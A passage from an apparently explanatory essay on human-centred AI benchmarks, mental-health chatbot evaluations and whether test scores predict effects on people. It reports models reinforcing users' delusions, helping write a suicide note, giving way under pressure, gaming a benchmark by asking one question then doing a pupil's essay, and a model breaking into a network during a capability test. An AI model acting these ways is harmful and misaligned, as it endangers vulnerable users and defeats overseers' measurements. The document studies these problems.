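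The experts were less sure about the tests themselves. They judged the example conversations adequate tests of the metric in 20 of 33 assessments, were unsure in ten and rejected them in three. If a conversation doesn't test the metric adequately, the result means little even when the judge scores it perfectly.

*CounselBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025), however, found that LLM judges overrated answers to mental-health questions and missed safety concerns that human experts noticed. ImpactBench's judge only has to decide whether a defined behaviour appears in a transcript, which is probably easier than rating the quality of advice. The CounselBench finding is still a reason to be careful with ImpactBench's mental-health scores.

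There is also a possible conflict of interest, because the judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, was one of the ten models tested. It came second on both polarities, behind GPT-5.6 Terra, another OpenAI model. Hiding the polarity from the judge helps a little, but a model can usually guess whether a behaviour such as "encourages secrecy from parents" is good or bad. The two OpenAI models may simply be better, and rerunning the verdicts with a judge from another company would be a fairly cheap way to find out.

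### Rankings, weights and letter grades

The main results give every conversation equal weight, so benchmarks with many metrics count for more. The Stanford taxonomy and KORA determine more than half of a model's negative score because they supply 183 of the 349 negative metrics. The team therefore recalculated the results with equal weight for each benchmark. But a benchmark with one negative metric then counts as much as the Stanford taxonomy, which has 109.

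The ten models kept the same order on positive metrics. On negative metrics, GPT-5.6 Luna fell from second to fourth and Claude Sonnet 5 rose from fourth to second. Terra stayed first and DeepSeek V4 Flash stayed last. Terra's initial lead over Luna on positive metrics was only 0.2 points, and it disappeared when the team left out either KORA or the Stanford taxonomy.

A model's rank can also depend heavily on the subject. GLM-5.2 came ninth overall on positive metrics but first on a benchmark of support for creative work. The ranking on the financial benchmark was closer to the reverse of the ranking elsewhere. The broad split between stronger and weaker models looks reliable, particularly on negative metrics, where pass rates ranged from 29.8% to 68.4%. Small differences between closely ranked models are much less reliable.

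MIT Media Lab's *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans*, the project's public website, presents the scores as an "AI Nutrition Label", with letter grades for behaviours such as avoiding sycophancy and promoting learning. A parent can understand a label more easily than a table of 809 metrics, and anyone who doubts a grade can trace it back to the transcripts.

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues argue against judging a model by a single score, but the label also gives an overall grade. In their example, Luna gets a B− for 0.71 and Claude Sonnet 5 gets a C+ for 0.69, which makes a gap of 0.02 look large. One of the website's sample labels, for an unnamed model, gives a B+ for 0.70, a higher grade than Luna's for a lower score. The separate grades are more useful because they show that Luna gets an F for promoting learning and Sonnet a D−, which a parent would want to know whatever the overall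 grade.

### The Flourishing AI Benchmark

An older benchmark, the Flourishing AI Benchmark, deals with the problem of averages differently. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) introduced it in July, in work directed by the technology company Gloo. Its 1,229 questions cover seven dimensions of a good life: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. Each question gets a single reply, so the benchmark can't detect a model that gives way under pressure, as Terra did over the job offer.

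About 69% of the questions have a correct answer on the paper's own breakdown, although its text says more than 75%. Many of these come from MMLU, a standard set of exam questions for language models. The objective questions on health, for instance, test anatomy, nutrition and professional medicine. A model's knowledge of health is some help to a user, but these questions don't test whether it would encourage her to see a doctor. A benchmark labelled "human-centred" can therefore include a good deal of ordinary knowledge testing.

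The remaining questions ask for advice on realistic problems, and LLM judges acting as experts in each field score the replies. Each judge answers weighted yes-or-no questions, such as whether the reply is actionable. Raw scores range from −103 to 32.5. Negative scores become zero, and the rest are rescaled to run from 0 to 100. As a result, a harmful reply and one that only declines to answer can both get zero. This is a strange way to score a conversation about a medical problem, where referring the user to a professional may be the best thing a chatbot can do. Hilliard and colleagues treat the question of when a model should defer to experts as outside the benchmark's scope.

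Each dimension has three component scores. The objective score, *O*, is the percentage of correct answers. The subjective score, *S*, is the average rating of the replies to that dimension's open questions. The tangential score, *T*, is based on ratings of replies to other dimensions' questions, when the judge marks those replies as relevant. For example, if a woman asks about retirement savings and the model suggests discussing this with her husband, the relationships judge can also score the reply. The score for a dimension is the geometric mean, (*O* × *S* × *T*)^(1/3), and the overall score is the geometric mean of the seven dimension scores.

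A geometric mean lowers the overall score of a model whose results are uneven. A model with 90 on one dimension and 10 on another has an arithmetic mean of 50 but a geometric mean of 30. In practice the penalty was small. OpenAI's o3, the best of the 28 models tested in 2025, scored between 66 and 88 on six dimensions and 43 on faith. Its arithmetic mean would have been about 73, and its geometric mean was 72. The penalty would be much larger for a model that scored very low on one dimension, since a zero on any dimension makes the overall score zero.

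No model reached 90, the threshold Hilliard and colleagues set for strong alignment with flourishing. They call it "somewhat arbitrary", and nothing in the method links it to a change in anyone's life. The models are well over a year old, so the scores are now useful mainly for showing how the benchmark works.

### MentalHealthBench

A company that expects some people to talk to its chatbot when they are miserable can learn more about how those conversations will go from a specialised test than from a few mental-health questions in a general benchmark. According to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (September 2026), more than 80 licensed mental-health experts helped develop the benchmark. Most earlier tests concentrated on emergencies, but OpenAI wanted to cover the wider range of things people bring to a chatbot, such as everyday stress, a difficult relationship or worry about someone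 they love.

DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), a machine-written Chinese news brief, reports that the benchmark contains 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages. They range from non-urgent problems to emergencies, and the simulated users include teenagers, adults and carers. The clinicians, from 22 countries, produced 5,262 weighted scoring criteria, a little over four per conversation. The weights let testers treat a missed suicide warning as far worse than a clumsy phrase. Testers using ImpactBench can't make that distinction within a metric because its verdicts are pass-or-fail.

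The criteria have some authority because so many clinicians were involved, and outsiders can challenge them because the benchmark is open. But OpenAI makes some of the models that people will use it to compare, so independent results are a useful check. In August 2026, the independent evaluator Transluce published a test of 77 model variants across more than 50,000 simulated conversations with users who were suicidal, psychotic or manic. Newer models responded much better than older ones to an obvious crisis, but they still sometimes struggled when the signs were less clear, as in role-play or creative writing about suicide.

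Transluce's conversations averaged about 20 messages, compared with at most 12 in ImpactBench. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised information about how people use their chatbots for mental-health support, which it used to make the simulations more realistic. Transluce's test covered only crises, however, so it can't replace a test of the everyday conversations that OpenAI had in mind.

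### Whose idea of a good life

In the course-choice example, a model passes only if it invites the learner to weigh the options herself. Plenty of people wouldn't want that. A tired parent picking an evening class might prefer a straight recommendation, and in some families a grandparent's opinion would settle the matter. A reply that the benchmark counts as respectful might seem evasive to these users. The objection is that such tests build in one view of how people ought to live and present it as a measurement.

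Six of the Flourishing AI Benchmark's seven dimensions come from the work of Tyler VanderWeele, who directs Harvard's Human Flourishing Program. He chose his core domains because nearly everyone wants them and people value them for their own sake, and he included financial stability because it helps sustain the others. He regarded religious community as a path to flourishing but did not make it a separate component. Hilliard and colleagues added faith as the seventh dimension, citing research by the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture.

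That decision lowered o3's overall score from about 78 to 72. All 28 models did badly on faith, with an average of 35. Leaving that dimension out would not have changed the order of the top three models. A religious user may think the lower score is more accurate, while an atheist may think it penalises models for something that isn't a fault.

The benchmark also has a separate Christian version, which is reasonable because a Christian school and a secular one may want different things from a chatbot. This suggests that one set of questions can't serve every community, even in a benchmark with a faith dimension. But if each group has its own version, the results no longer give everyone a common standard for comparing models.

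The disagreement among ImpactBench's reviewers seems at first to support the objection. Four or five experts scored the same conversations on four metrics, and the team measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The four values ranged from 0.121 to 0.538, all below the 0.667 that researchers conventionally require for even tentative conclusions. The lowest value was for whether a model helps learners build their own understanding step by step, where two reviewers gave the same answer only 44% of the time.

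These figures are rough because they come from nine conversations per metric with an earlier set of models. They measure how far reviewers agreed on whether a model had met a criterion, and people can agree on that while disagreeing about whether the criterion is a good one. Some reviewers raised a problem of definition, asking for a clearer distinction between supporting a learner's reasoning and just giving her instructions. Others disagreed about values and doubted that feeling close to an AI is always harmful. Yet the reviewers agreed fairly well on the metric about correcting a false sense of intimacy, with an alpha of 0.521.

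The low alpha is more damaging to ImpactBench's finding on learning. If experts can't agree whether a model has supported a learner, it is hard to know what a pass rate of 45.9% means. The finding covers many other metrics, and some of the failures are obvious, such as writing the whole essay. But for subtler behaviour, the experts would need a more precise definition before readers could put much trust in the score.

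Archiwaranguprok and colleagues accept that people disagree about what flourishing is. They address this partly through the open submission process, which lets communities propose criteria that the original team missed. This should broaden the benchmark, and it is better than leaving the choice to one developer, but it can't settle a direct conflict. If one group submits "gives a clear recommendation" as a good behaviour and another submits it as a bad one, somebody has to reject one of them or let the two cancel out in the total. Contributors also have to support their proposals with research, which is easier for a psychologist than for a parents' group.

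Reporting the dimensions separately is better for many purposes because users can choose their own weights. A parent worried about emotional dependence can look at that result and ignore creativity, and readers of Hilliard and colleagues can skip the faith score if they don't care about it. Users still have to accept the designers' view of good behaviour within each dimension, unless they go through the individual metrics and discard the ones they disagree with. Few parents will do this, although ImpactBench makes it possible.

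Defenders of human-centred tests can also point out that technical safety tests rest on value judgements. Someone has to decide which harms to test for, whose safety matters most and how much danger is too much. OpenAI made such a choice when it defined its "Critical" level. Technical tests therefore aren't neutral, but the two kinds of test still differ in where values usually enter. People may disagree about whether UK AISI should spend its money on simulated company networks and still agree that a model has broken into one. Scoring the course choice itself requires a value judgement, so people can agree about every word in the transcript and still disagree about whether the model did well.

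How much this matters depends on the metric. Hardly anyone will defend a chatbot that encourages a teenager's suicidal thoughts or tells her to hide them from her parents, and a company could reasonably delay a launch over such a result. It would have a weaker case for delaying a launch over a chatbot that recommends courses to adults who ask for recommendations.

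## Whether test scores predict what happens to people

Suppose the company's chatbot does badly on a homework benchmark because it writes essays for pupils who ask for them. One pupil might hand in the essay unread and learn nothing, while another might study how its argument works and write a better essay herself the following week. The chatbot's score is the same in both cases because the test ends with its reply.

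### From ability to outcome

A chatbot's effect on a person depends on a chain of steps. The model has an ability, such as explaining how to structure an essay. In a given conversation, it uses that ability or does something else, such as writing the essay for the user. The user then acts on the reply or ignores it, which eventually leads to a result such as a better or worse exam mark.

Capability evaluations measure only what a model can do. Propensity tests, red-teaming and most human-centred benchmarks measure only how it behaves. Uplift studies measure what people achieve on a task while they have access to the system, and outcome studies measure the eventual result, which may come months later.

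ImpactBench measures only what Archiwaranguprok and colleagues call "observable assistant behavior", and they say that evaluation must ultimately relate such behaviour to validated human outcomes. They had reasons for choosing these behaviours. For instance, research suggests that pupils who rely on AI without guidance learn less. But nobody has yet shown that a model with a higher ImpactBench score leaves its users better off.

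A score can mislead because the test measured the behaviour badly, or because the behaviour doesn't have the effect the designers expected. Better prompts and judges can fix bad measurement, but only a study of people can show whether the behaviour has that effect.

### People asking about symptoms

Medicine is a good test of the chain because doctors can agree in advance on the right answers. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), three doctors wrote ten everyday scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen those answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

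The researchers then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used chatbots, one built on GPT-4o, one on Llama 3 and one on Command R+. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. Each person worked through up to two scenarios, and each group produced 600 responses.

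When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models did much worse, and the transcripts show roughly where the information got lost:

| Share of cases with at least one relevant condition (%) | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
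|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the whole scenario | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| Mentioned during a conversation with a person | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |
| Named by the person afterwards | under 34.5 | under 34.5 | under 34.5 |

Some of the loss happened because users left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a brain bleed in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

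Users also lost some correct suggestions when they chose among them. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so their choices were only slightly more likely to be correct than the models' suggestions.

The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with the chatbot users. Chatbot users succeeded in under 34.5% of cases, which puts the control group at no more than about 48%, so people with search engines also failed more than half the time. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a course of action, and only 43% of all responses were right.

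Bean and colleagues found that models' scores on a standard benchmark were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using the models. They picked out 236 questions on the relevant conditions from MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, and compared each model's score with its users' results on the matching scenario. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%.

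The participants weren't ill and earned £2.25 each, so they may have taken less care than someone with real chest pain. The data are also from August to October 2024, and models have improved greatly since then. A current model may be much better at asking for missing symptoms, so these percentages are a poor guide to how well people would do with one. The result still matters for how to test, because a company that relied on exam scores in 2024 would have badly misjudged how well its users would do, and a higher exam score today doesn't remove that problem.

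### Simulated users

Recruiting 1,298 people is expensive, so Bean and colleagues also tried replacing them with language models playing patients. The simulated patients did better than the human participants, choosing the right course of action 57.3% of the time and naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. Their choices also varied far less. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did.

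A simulation that overestimates people's scores could still be useful if it showed which scenarios they find hard. If it did this perfectly, a scenario with a simulated score ten points higher than another's would also have a real score ten points higher, a slope of 1. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for the course of action and between −0.17 and −0.01 for naming conditions. With only ten scenarios per model, these estimates are rough and don't rule out a modest relationship, but they do rule out one close enough for simulated patients to replace real ones.

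The problem also appears outside medicine. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) replaced the simulated user in a 165-task benchmark with 451 real people, then compared 31 simulators with them. The best simulator scored 76.0 on a 0–100 index of how closely its behaviour and feedback resembled a real user's, while humans scored 92.7. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) cites earlier comparisons in which results from simulated users were poor estimates of how well AI agents performed with real users and hid differences between demographic groups.

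This is a concern for ImpactBench and Transluce's mental-health evaluation because both use simulated users. Transluce had better reasons than cost for using them. Researchers can't ethically expose suicidal people to a chatbot that might encourage suicide, and testing every model with the same 157 simulated users makes comparisons fairer. The anonymised usage data from OpenAI and Anthropic should make the models behave in the test more as they do in real conversations, but it doesn't show what real people did afterwards.

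### The app and the programming interface

Transluce defined 14 behaviours with more than 30 clinical experts, and its judges scored each conversation for them. Half of the behaviours have a clinically validated and well-understood effect on people in crisis, so outside evidence connects them to outcomes. The other half are more exploratory. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

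Helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly appear in the same reply, according to Axios' *Study* (2026), a news report on the evaluation. A model might urge a user to seek support and also help him write the farewell note he asked for. A benchmark that checked only for a referral would pass this reply.

Transluce ran most of its tests through APIs, as most evaluators do, but consumers use apps. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access to study the difference. It found that, apart from banners showing crisis resources, models in the apps were not generally safer than the same models through the API. A company therefore shouldn't assume its app will correct bad behaviour that testers find in the model. Transluce couldn't make the comparison for older models such as GPT-4o, which were no longer in the apps.

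Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Suicide-Related Responses from AI Chatbots through Consumer-Facing Interfaces and APIs*, found that AI models gave direct answers to suicide-related questions more often through the API than in the app. In February and March 2026 they put 30 questions to five models, asking each question 100 times through the app and 100 times through the API. The models answered directly in 77.4% of cases through the API and 62.2% in the app. For the questions that clinicians had rated as very high risk, the figures were 24.8% and 4.6%.

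The two findings may be compatible. Cantor and colleagues asked single, explicit questions, which are relatively easy for a filter to catch. Transluce's simulated users revealed their distress over a long conversation, in which many messages might look harmless on their own. Cantor and colleagues also counted a reply that only pointed to a crisis line as safer than an answer, while Transluce disregarded the resource banners. The models and dates differed too, so it is unclear which difference explains the contrast.

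The gap between API and app behaviour can change direction. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each with two ChatGPT models, using a simulated user prone to conspiracy theories or delusions. Research assistants copied the messages into the app by hand. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the API as in the app. It was also 40 times as likely to refer the user to help when used in the app. GPT-5 behaved worse in the app, though the difference was smaller. When the researchers tested the same API endpoint again two months later, its behaviour had completely reversed.

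That study was small, it tested models that are now old, and its two human graders agreed only moderately. But together with the other two studies, it suggests that testers can't estimate an app's score by applying a standard correction to the API score.

### Four weeks with a chatbot

We could know exactly how a chatbot behaves and still not know how it affects people over time. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of nine conditions, which paired one of three versions of the chatbot (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) with one of three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or on any topic the participant liked).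 They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

Over the four weeks, participants became slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. Everyone had a chatbot, so the trial can't show that the chatbot caused either change. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season might explain both.

People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and they socialised less. This finding is a correlation, because participants chose how long to talk. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but a breakup in the second week, for example, could still have made someone lonelier and led them to talk to the chatbot more.

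The comparisons between versions are more informative because the researchers assigned people to versions at random. At the same level of daily use, people with an emotionally engaging voice were less emotionally dependent than people with text (a coefficient of 0.11 on a scale from 1 to 5). A benchmark designer might reasonably have expected the opposite and treated that voice as a risk for dependence.

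Holding time constant matters because people with the engaging voice talked for 6.16 minutes a day on average, compared with 4.35 minutes for text. If a warmer voice makes people more dependent by keeping them talking, the analysis leaves out that part of the effect. The company would want to know the total effect of giving someone the engaging voice, including the effect of any extra time she spends with it, and this coefficient doesn't measure that.

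People who discussed personal topics with the chatbot ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent on it than people who chose their own topics. A metric that scores inviting users to discuss personal matters as simply good or bad would miss one of these effects.

The effects were all small, as one might expect from about five minutes a day, and we can infer little from them about people who talk to a chatbot for hours. A later experiment, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), added the missing comparison by assigning some people to the companion chatbot Replika and others to an activity without AI. It also cites evidence that a relationship with a chatbot takes about a week of regular contact to form. An ImpactBench conversation has at most six exchanges, so it can't show what happens once such a relationship has formed.

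### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

It would be much cheaper to ask users whether a chatbot had helped them. METR's trial with programmers shows how wrong the answers can be. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, had 16 experienced developers list 246 real tasks on software projects that they had worked on for five years on average. The equivalent of a coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. The measure was the percentage change in time:

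S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

Tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Among outside experts, economists predicted a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers 38%. Earlier experiments had found that AI sped people up by 21% and 56%, but on artificial coding tasks.

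The trial also relied on developers to report their own working times. But remembering how long a task took is easier than judging how long it would have taken without AI, and random assignment made that judgement unnecessary.

The slowdown is out of date, since the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second trial, which METR began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had been in the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new recruits, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

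Becker and colleagues think the true speed-up was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI helped most. As a tool becomes more useful, fewer people will agree to go without it, so it becomes harder to compare work done with and without AI.

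A survey avoids that difficulty but again relies on people to judge their own gains. In May 2026, METR (2026) reported that respondents estimated a median 3-fold increase in their speed from AI and a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of their work. METR staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, possibly because they knew how badly people had misjudged this before.

Speed is also only a proxy for useful work. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* describes a study in which developers with AI tools wrote much more code but did not release correspondingly more software. An outcome study can therefore also be a poor guide to useful work if it measures only an intermediate result, such as the amount of code written.

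### When a proxy can support a decision

How much the gap matters for a technical evaluation depends on the threat. A capability test provides direct evidence of whether a model could break into a network on its own, because no user is involved. But if the concern is that a novice will break in with a chatbot's help, the medical trial suggests that people may get far less out of a model than testers do, so estimating the danger requires an uplift study.

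Human-centred benchmarks nearly always depend on the later steps in the chain, because they are meant to support conclusions about users. Researchers need to validate a score against outcomes before anyone bases a decision about users' welfare on it. Until then, a low score for learning is a good reason to investigate the chatbot, but not enough for a ministry to conclude that it harms pupils. Nor is a high score enough for the company to advertise that the chatbot teaches them.

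Some AI behaviour, such as encouraging a teenager's suicidal thoughts, is reason enough for a company to act, whatever happens to the user afterwards. A test score for that behaviour isn't really a proxy for harm, so the company needn't wait for a trial that measures the effects on people.

Unvalidated benchmarks can also influence what developers work on. In a 2025 blog post, *Benchmarks distract us from what matters*, Reiter complains that researchers favour what is easy to measure. He wants to use AI to support patients, and he has repeatedly seen models write things that upset them. Few benchmarks cover this, so people treat it as less important, which further reduces interest in building benchmarks for it. He would like more human evaluation and more measurement of real-world impact, but doubts either will come soon.

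### A study that would validate a benchmark

The company could validate its homework benchmark in schools. It would build several versions of the chatbot from one model, differing only in how readily they do pupils' work for them. Testers would run the benchmark on each version through the app that pupils will use. Researchers would then randomly assign each class to one version, or to no chatbot, for a term. Every class would sit the same exam at the end of the term and another a few months later, both without the chatbot.

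If the benchmark is a good proxy, pupils who use the higher-scoring versions should get higher marks. If they don't, the transcripts and the pupils' work can help show why. The chatbot may have given in to real pupils more easily than to simulated ones. Pupils may have grown tired of its questions and got their essays from another chatbot. Or they may have done all the reasoning it asked for and learned no more than anyone else, in which case the designers were wrong about what helps pupils learn.

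Such a study would have to be large. Suppose the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in exam marks between two versions, at the usual 5% significance level. If pupils' marks were independent, the study would need 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.2², or about 392 pupils per version. But pupils in the same class share a teacher, so their marks are likely to be correlated. With 25 pupils in a class and a correlation of 0.1, the number rises by a factor of 1 + 24 × 0.1, or 3.4, to about 1,330 pupils in 53 classes per version. Adjusting for earlier marks would reduce this. Comparing five or six versions would be better than comparing two, because an accidental difference between versions is less likely to explain a trend across all of them.

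Schools might object to the group without a chatbot, as METR's developers did. A partial solution might be to give every group a chatbot and compare versions, as METR did with AI models in a recent pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). The researchers randomly assigned participants to the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had up to eight hours for the same task, speeding up a program that trains a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which is 1.8 times as fast. In schools, this design would still show whether the benchmark ranks the versions correctly, but not whether any of them is better for pupils than no chatbot.

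The company would probably have replaced the model by the time the second exam results arrived. The study would still be useful because it tests whether a certain way of treating pupils helps them learn, which depends more on the pupils than on the model. The company could then run the validated benchmark on each new model in a few days. The main danger is that developers will start training models to pass the benchmark. A model might learn to ask one thoughtful question, which is enough to pass, and then write the essay for the pupil. To catch this, researchers would have to keep comparing benchmark scores with how the chatbot behaves in real conversations with pupils, and repeat the exam study if the two began to diverge.

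## The argument for replacement, premise by premise

Validating the homework benchmark would take the company months and involve thousands of pupils. It could spend the same money on harder hacking tests. Critics of current practice think testers already put too much effort into models and too little into people. The strongest case for switching entirely would run like this:

1. The purpose of assessing AI is to know how it affects people.
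2. Tests of a model alone don't tell us that.
3. What evaluators measure steers what developers build.
4. Money, expertise and attention for testing are limited.
5. So tests of people with AI should take the place of tests of models alone.

This argument joins up points that different people have made for different purposes, and several of them explicitly reject its conclusion.

### Critics of rankings and critics of safety tests

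Many of the critics have in mind rankings of how well models do on exams, coding problems and other human work. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, argue that researchers should "increasingly use" centaur evaluations, in which a person and an AI system do a task together. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, object to the convention that a problem counts as solved once a model working alone beats a human. They call this the "Replacement Paradigm", referring to AI replacing people, not one kind of test replacing another. They say explicitly that they don't want to abandon tests of models alone, which they think answer a different question.

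Angela Aristidou, a professor at University College London, proposed "human–AI, context-specific evaluation" in MIT Technology Review in March 2026. It tests AI together with the people who use it, in the setting where they use it. A school, for example, would test how well its own teachers and pupils work with a chatbot. This suits buyers well because they know their setting, but it is harder for the developer of a general-purpose chatbot, who must decide whether to launch it before most of the settings exist.

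Other critics do attack safety testing. The Collective Intelligence Project's post *When Safety Evals Select Against the Best Responses* argues that tests of whether a chatbot avoids harm can reward bland answers. Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre, thinks the industry has relied too heavily on general benchmarks. Her comments appeared in August 2026 in coverage of a plan to have people and AI judge models' safety together, which is described in Deccan Chronicle's *Former Google Researchers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid to Prevent Rogue Models* (2026). According to the AI Now Institute, she wants safety researchers to design evaluations for the many ways people use AI in daily life. She compares this with medicine, where researchers test a drug for a specific illness, dose and type of patient rather than declaring it safe in general.

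Her comparison supports testing in context, but it gives little reason to give up tests without people. Drug companies test new compounds for toxicity in the laboratory before giving them to volunteers, and a bad result can end the project at that stage. Capability tests and red-teaming can do the same for AI. A doctor also usually decides whether a patient gets a powerful drug, whereas chatbot users decide for themselves what to use it for, including those who want to make a poison.

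### What assessment is for

It seems hard to deny that we assess AI to find out how it affects people. Erika Anderson, founder of Building Humane Technology, told the technology site Built In that companies can release a model that "aces every technical benchmark but still encourages someone's suicide". If that happened, few people would care about the model's benchmark scores.

But "people" could mean the chatbot's users or everyone. If it means users, the first premise leaves out victims of misuse, whom a company must also consider when deciding whether to launch the chatbot. If it means everyone, the first premise is true, but testing whether the chatbot can break into a hospital's network also tests how it might affect people. So the first premise is plausible only if "people" means everyone, while the second is true of every technical test only if it means users.

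Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check*, make the point more carefully. They distinguish a system's immediate outputs, such as an inaccurate or toxic answer, from second-order effects, the longer-term results of using it, such as changes in how people behave. Benchmarks assess immediate outputs, so studying second-order effects requires other methods. Schwartz and colleagues therefore call for "expansion beyond" static tests. They would use red-teaming to find failures and field testing to see to what extent those failures occur in regular use.

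### What a test without people leaves out

There is fairly strong evidence that a model's performance alone is a poor guide to how well people do with it. In the medical trial, people using the models did far worse than the models did alone. Kulveit and colleagues cite an experiment on creative work in which non-experts came closer to experts' standard when a model gave feedback on their drafts. When the same kind of model did most of the writing, experts did worse because they anchored on its text. Testing the model alone would have missed this difference. They also cite a finding that making a model more accurate can make the human-AI team perform worse, because people find it harder to predict when a complex model will be wrong.

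*CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models do a task with how well they help with it. On seven realistic work tasks, each model either produced the finished work or wrote advice for a weaker model, which then did the work. A panel of LLM judges compared the results without knowing which was which. The two rankings were only modestly correlated, and on five of the seven tasks the model that was best at doing the work was not the best at helping. On three tasks the weaker model did better with no advice than with advice from any of the others. Averaged over the tasks, only one model's advice was better than none.

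But no humans took part in CentaurBench. An office worker might ignore bad advice that a weaker model would follow, or ask a question that made good advice more useful. So the results show that doing a task and helping with it are different skills, but they don't show which model will help a person most. They also show that researchers can measure something closer to helpfulness without recruiting anyone, which slightly weakens the case for replacing every test that lacks people.

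A centaur evaluation, as the project page, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, describes it, has three required parts. The designers specify who the human is and what training they get, what the human and the model can each see and do, and how to score the result. If *K* is the computing budget and *L* is the number of minutes of human time, the performance of a person working with model *i* is

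Y = fᵢ(K, L)

The page recommends reporting this alongside two baselines, the person alone, fᵢ(0, L), and the model alone, fᵢ(K, 0). Suppose an office worker writing a batch of letters alone scores 60, a chatbot alone scores 75, and the two together score 70. Together they score ten points higher than the worker alone, but five points lower than the chatbot alone. The worker's employer can't discover the five-point loss without testing the chatbot alone. A full centaur evaluation therefore includes the kind of test that would be dropped under the replacement argument.

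Testing the model alone is also the right approach for some dangers. When GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy, no person helped it, and adding one would have made it harder to tell what the model could do on its own. Kulveit and colleagues praise dangerous-capability tests as good practice, but they describe them as essentially tests of a human–AI team and say that looking only at the AI would greatly underestimate the risk. They are right about a skilled attacker who can correct the model's mistakes, but the medical trial suggests they may be wrong about a novice.

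Many model-only tests are also badly made. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues cite a review of 445 benchmarks, which found that only 16% used any statistical testing and that nearly every paper had some weakness in construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it claims to. These are reasons to build better tests, but adding people to a test would not make a vague definition clearer.

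### How measurement steers developers

Developers compete on published scores, so those scores can influence what they build. Andreas Haupt argues on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab page that if we measure how models do on human tasks, we will improve them at those tasks and not at working with humans. Technology that complements workers tends to raise their productivity and create new tasks, while technology that substitutes for them can lower wages and increase inequality. Kulveit and colleagues worry that rankings of AI against humans push developers towards substitution. That is plausible, but customers will also pay to automate work, so changing the rankings may have less effect than Kulveit and colleagues hope.

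Steering can also justify better tests of models alone. In The Regulatory Review's *It's Time for Humanity's Best Exam for AI*, Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, suggests redirecting the competition between labs towards public problems. His examples include detecting early diabetic eye disease from scans with over 95% accuracy and designing three new antibiotics. A model could attempt much of this with no user involved. Frazier thinks current testing focuses too much on danger, but says assessing risks remains crucial.

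Tests for dangerous abilities influence developers differently. A company that tops a coding ranking will advertise it, but a high score on a hacking evaluation may oblige the company to add safeguards or delay a launch. Dropping the hacking evaluation would remove one of the company's reasons to build those safeguards.

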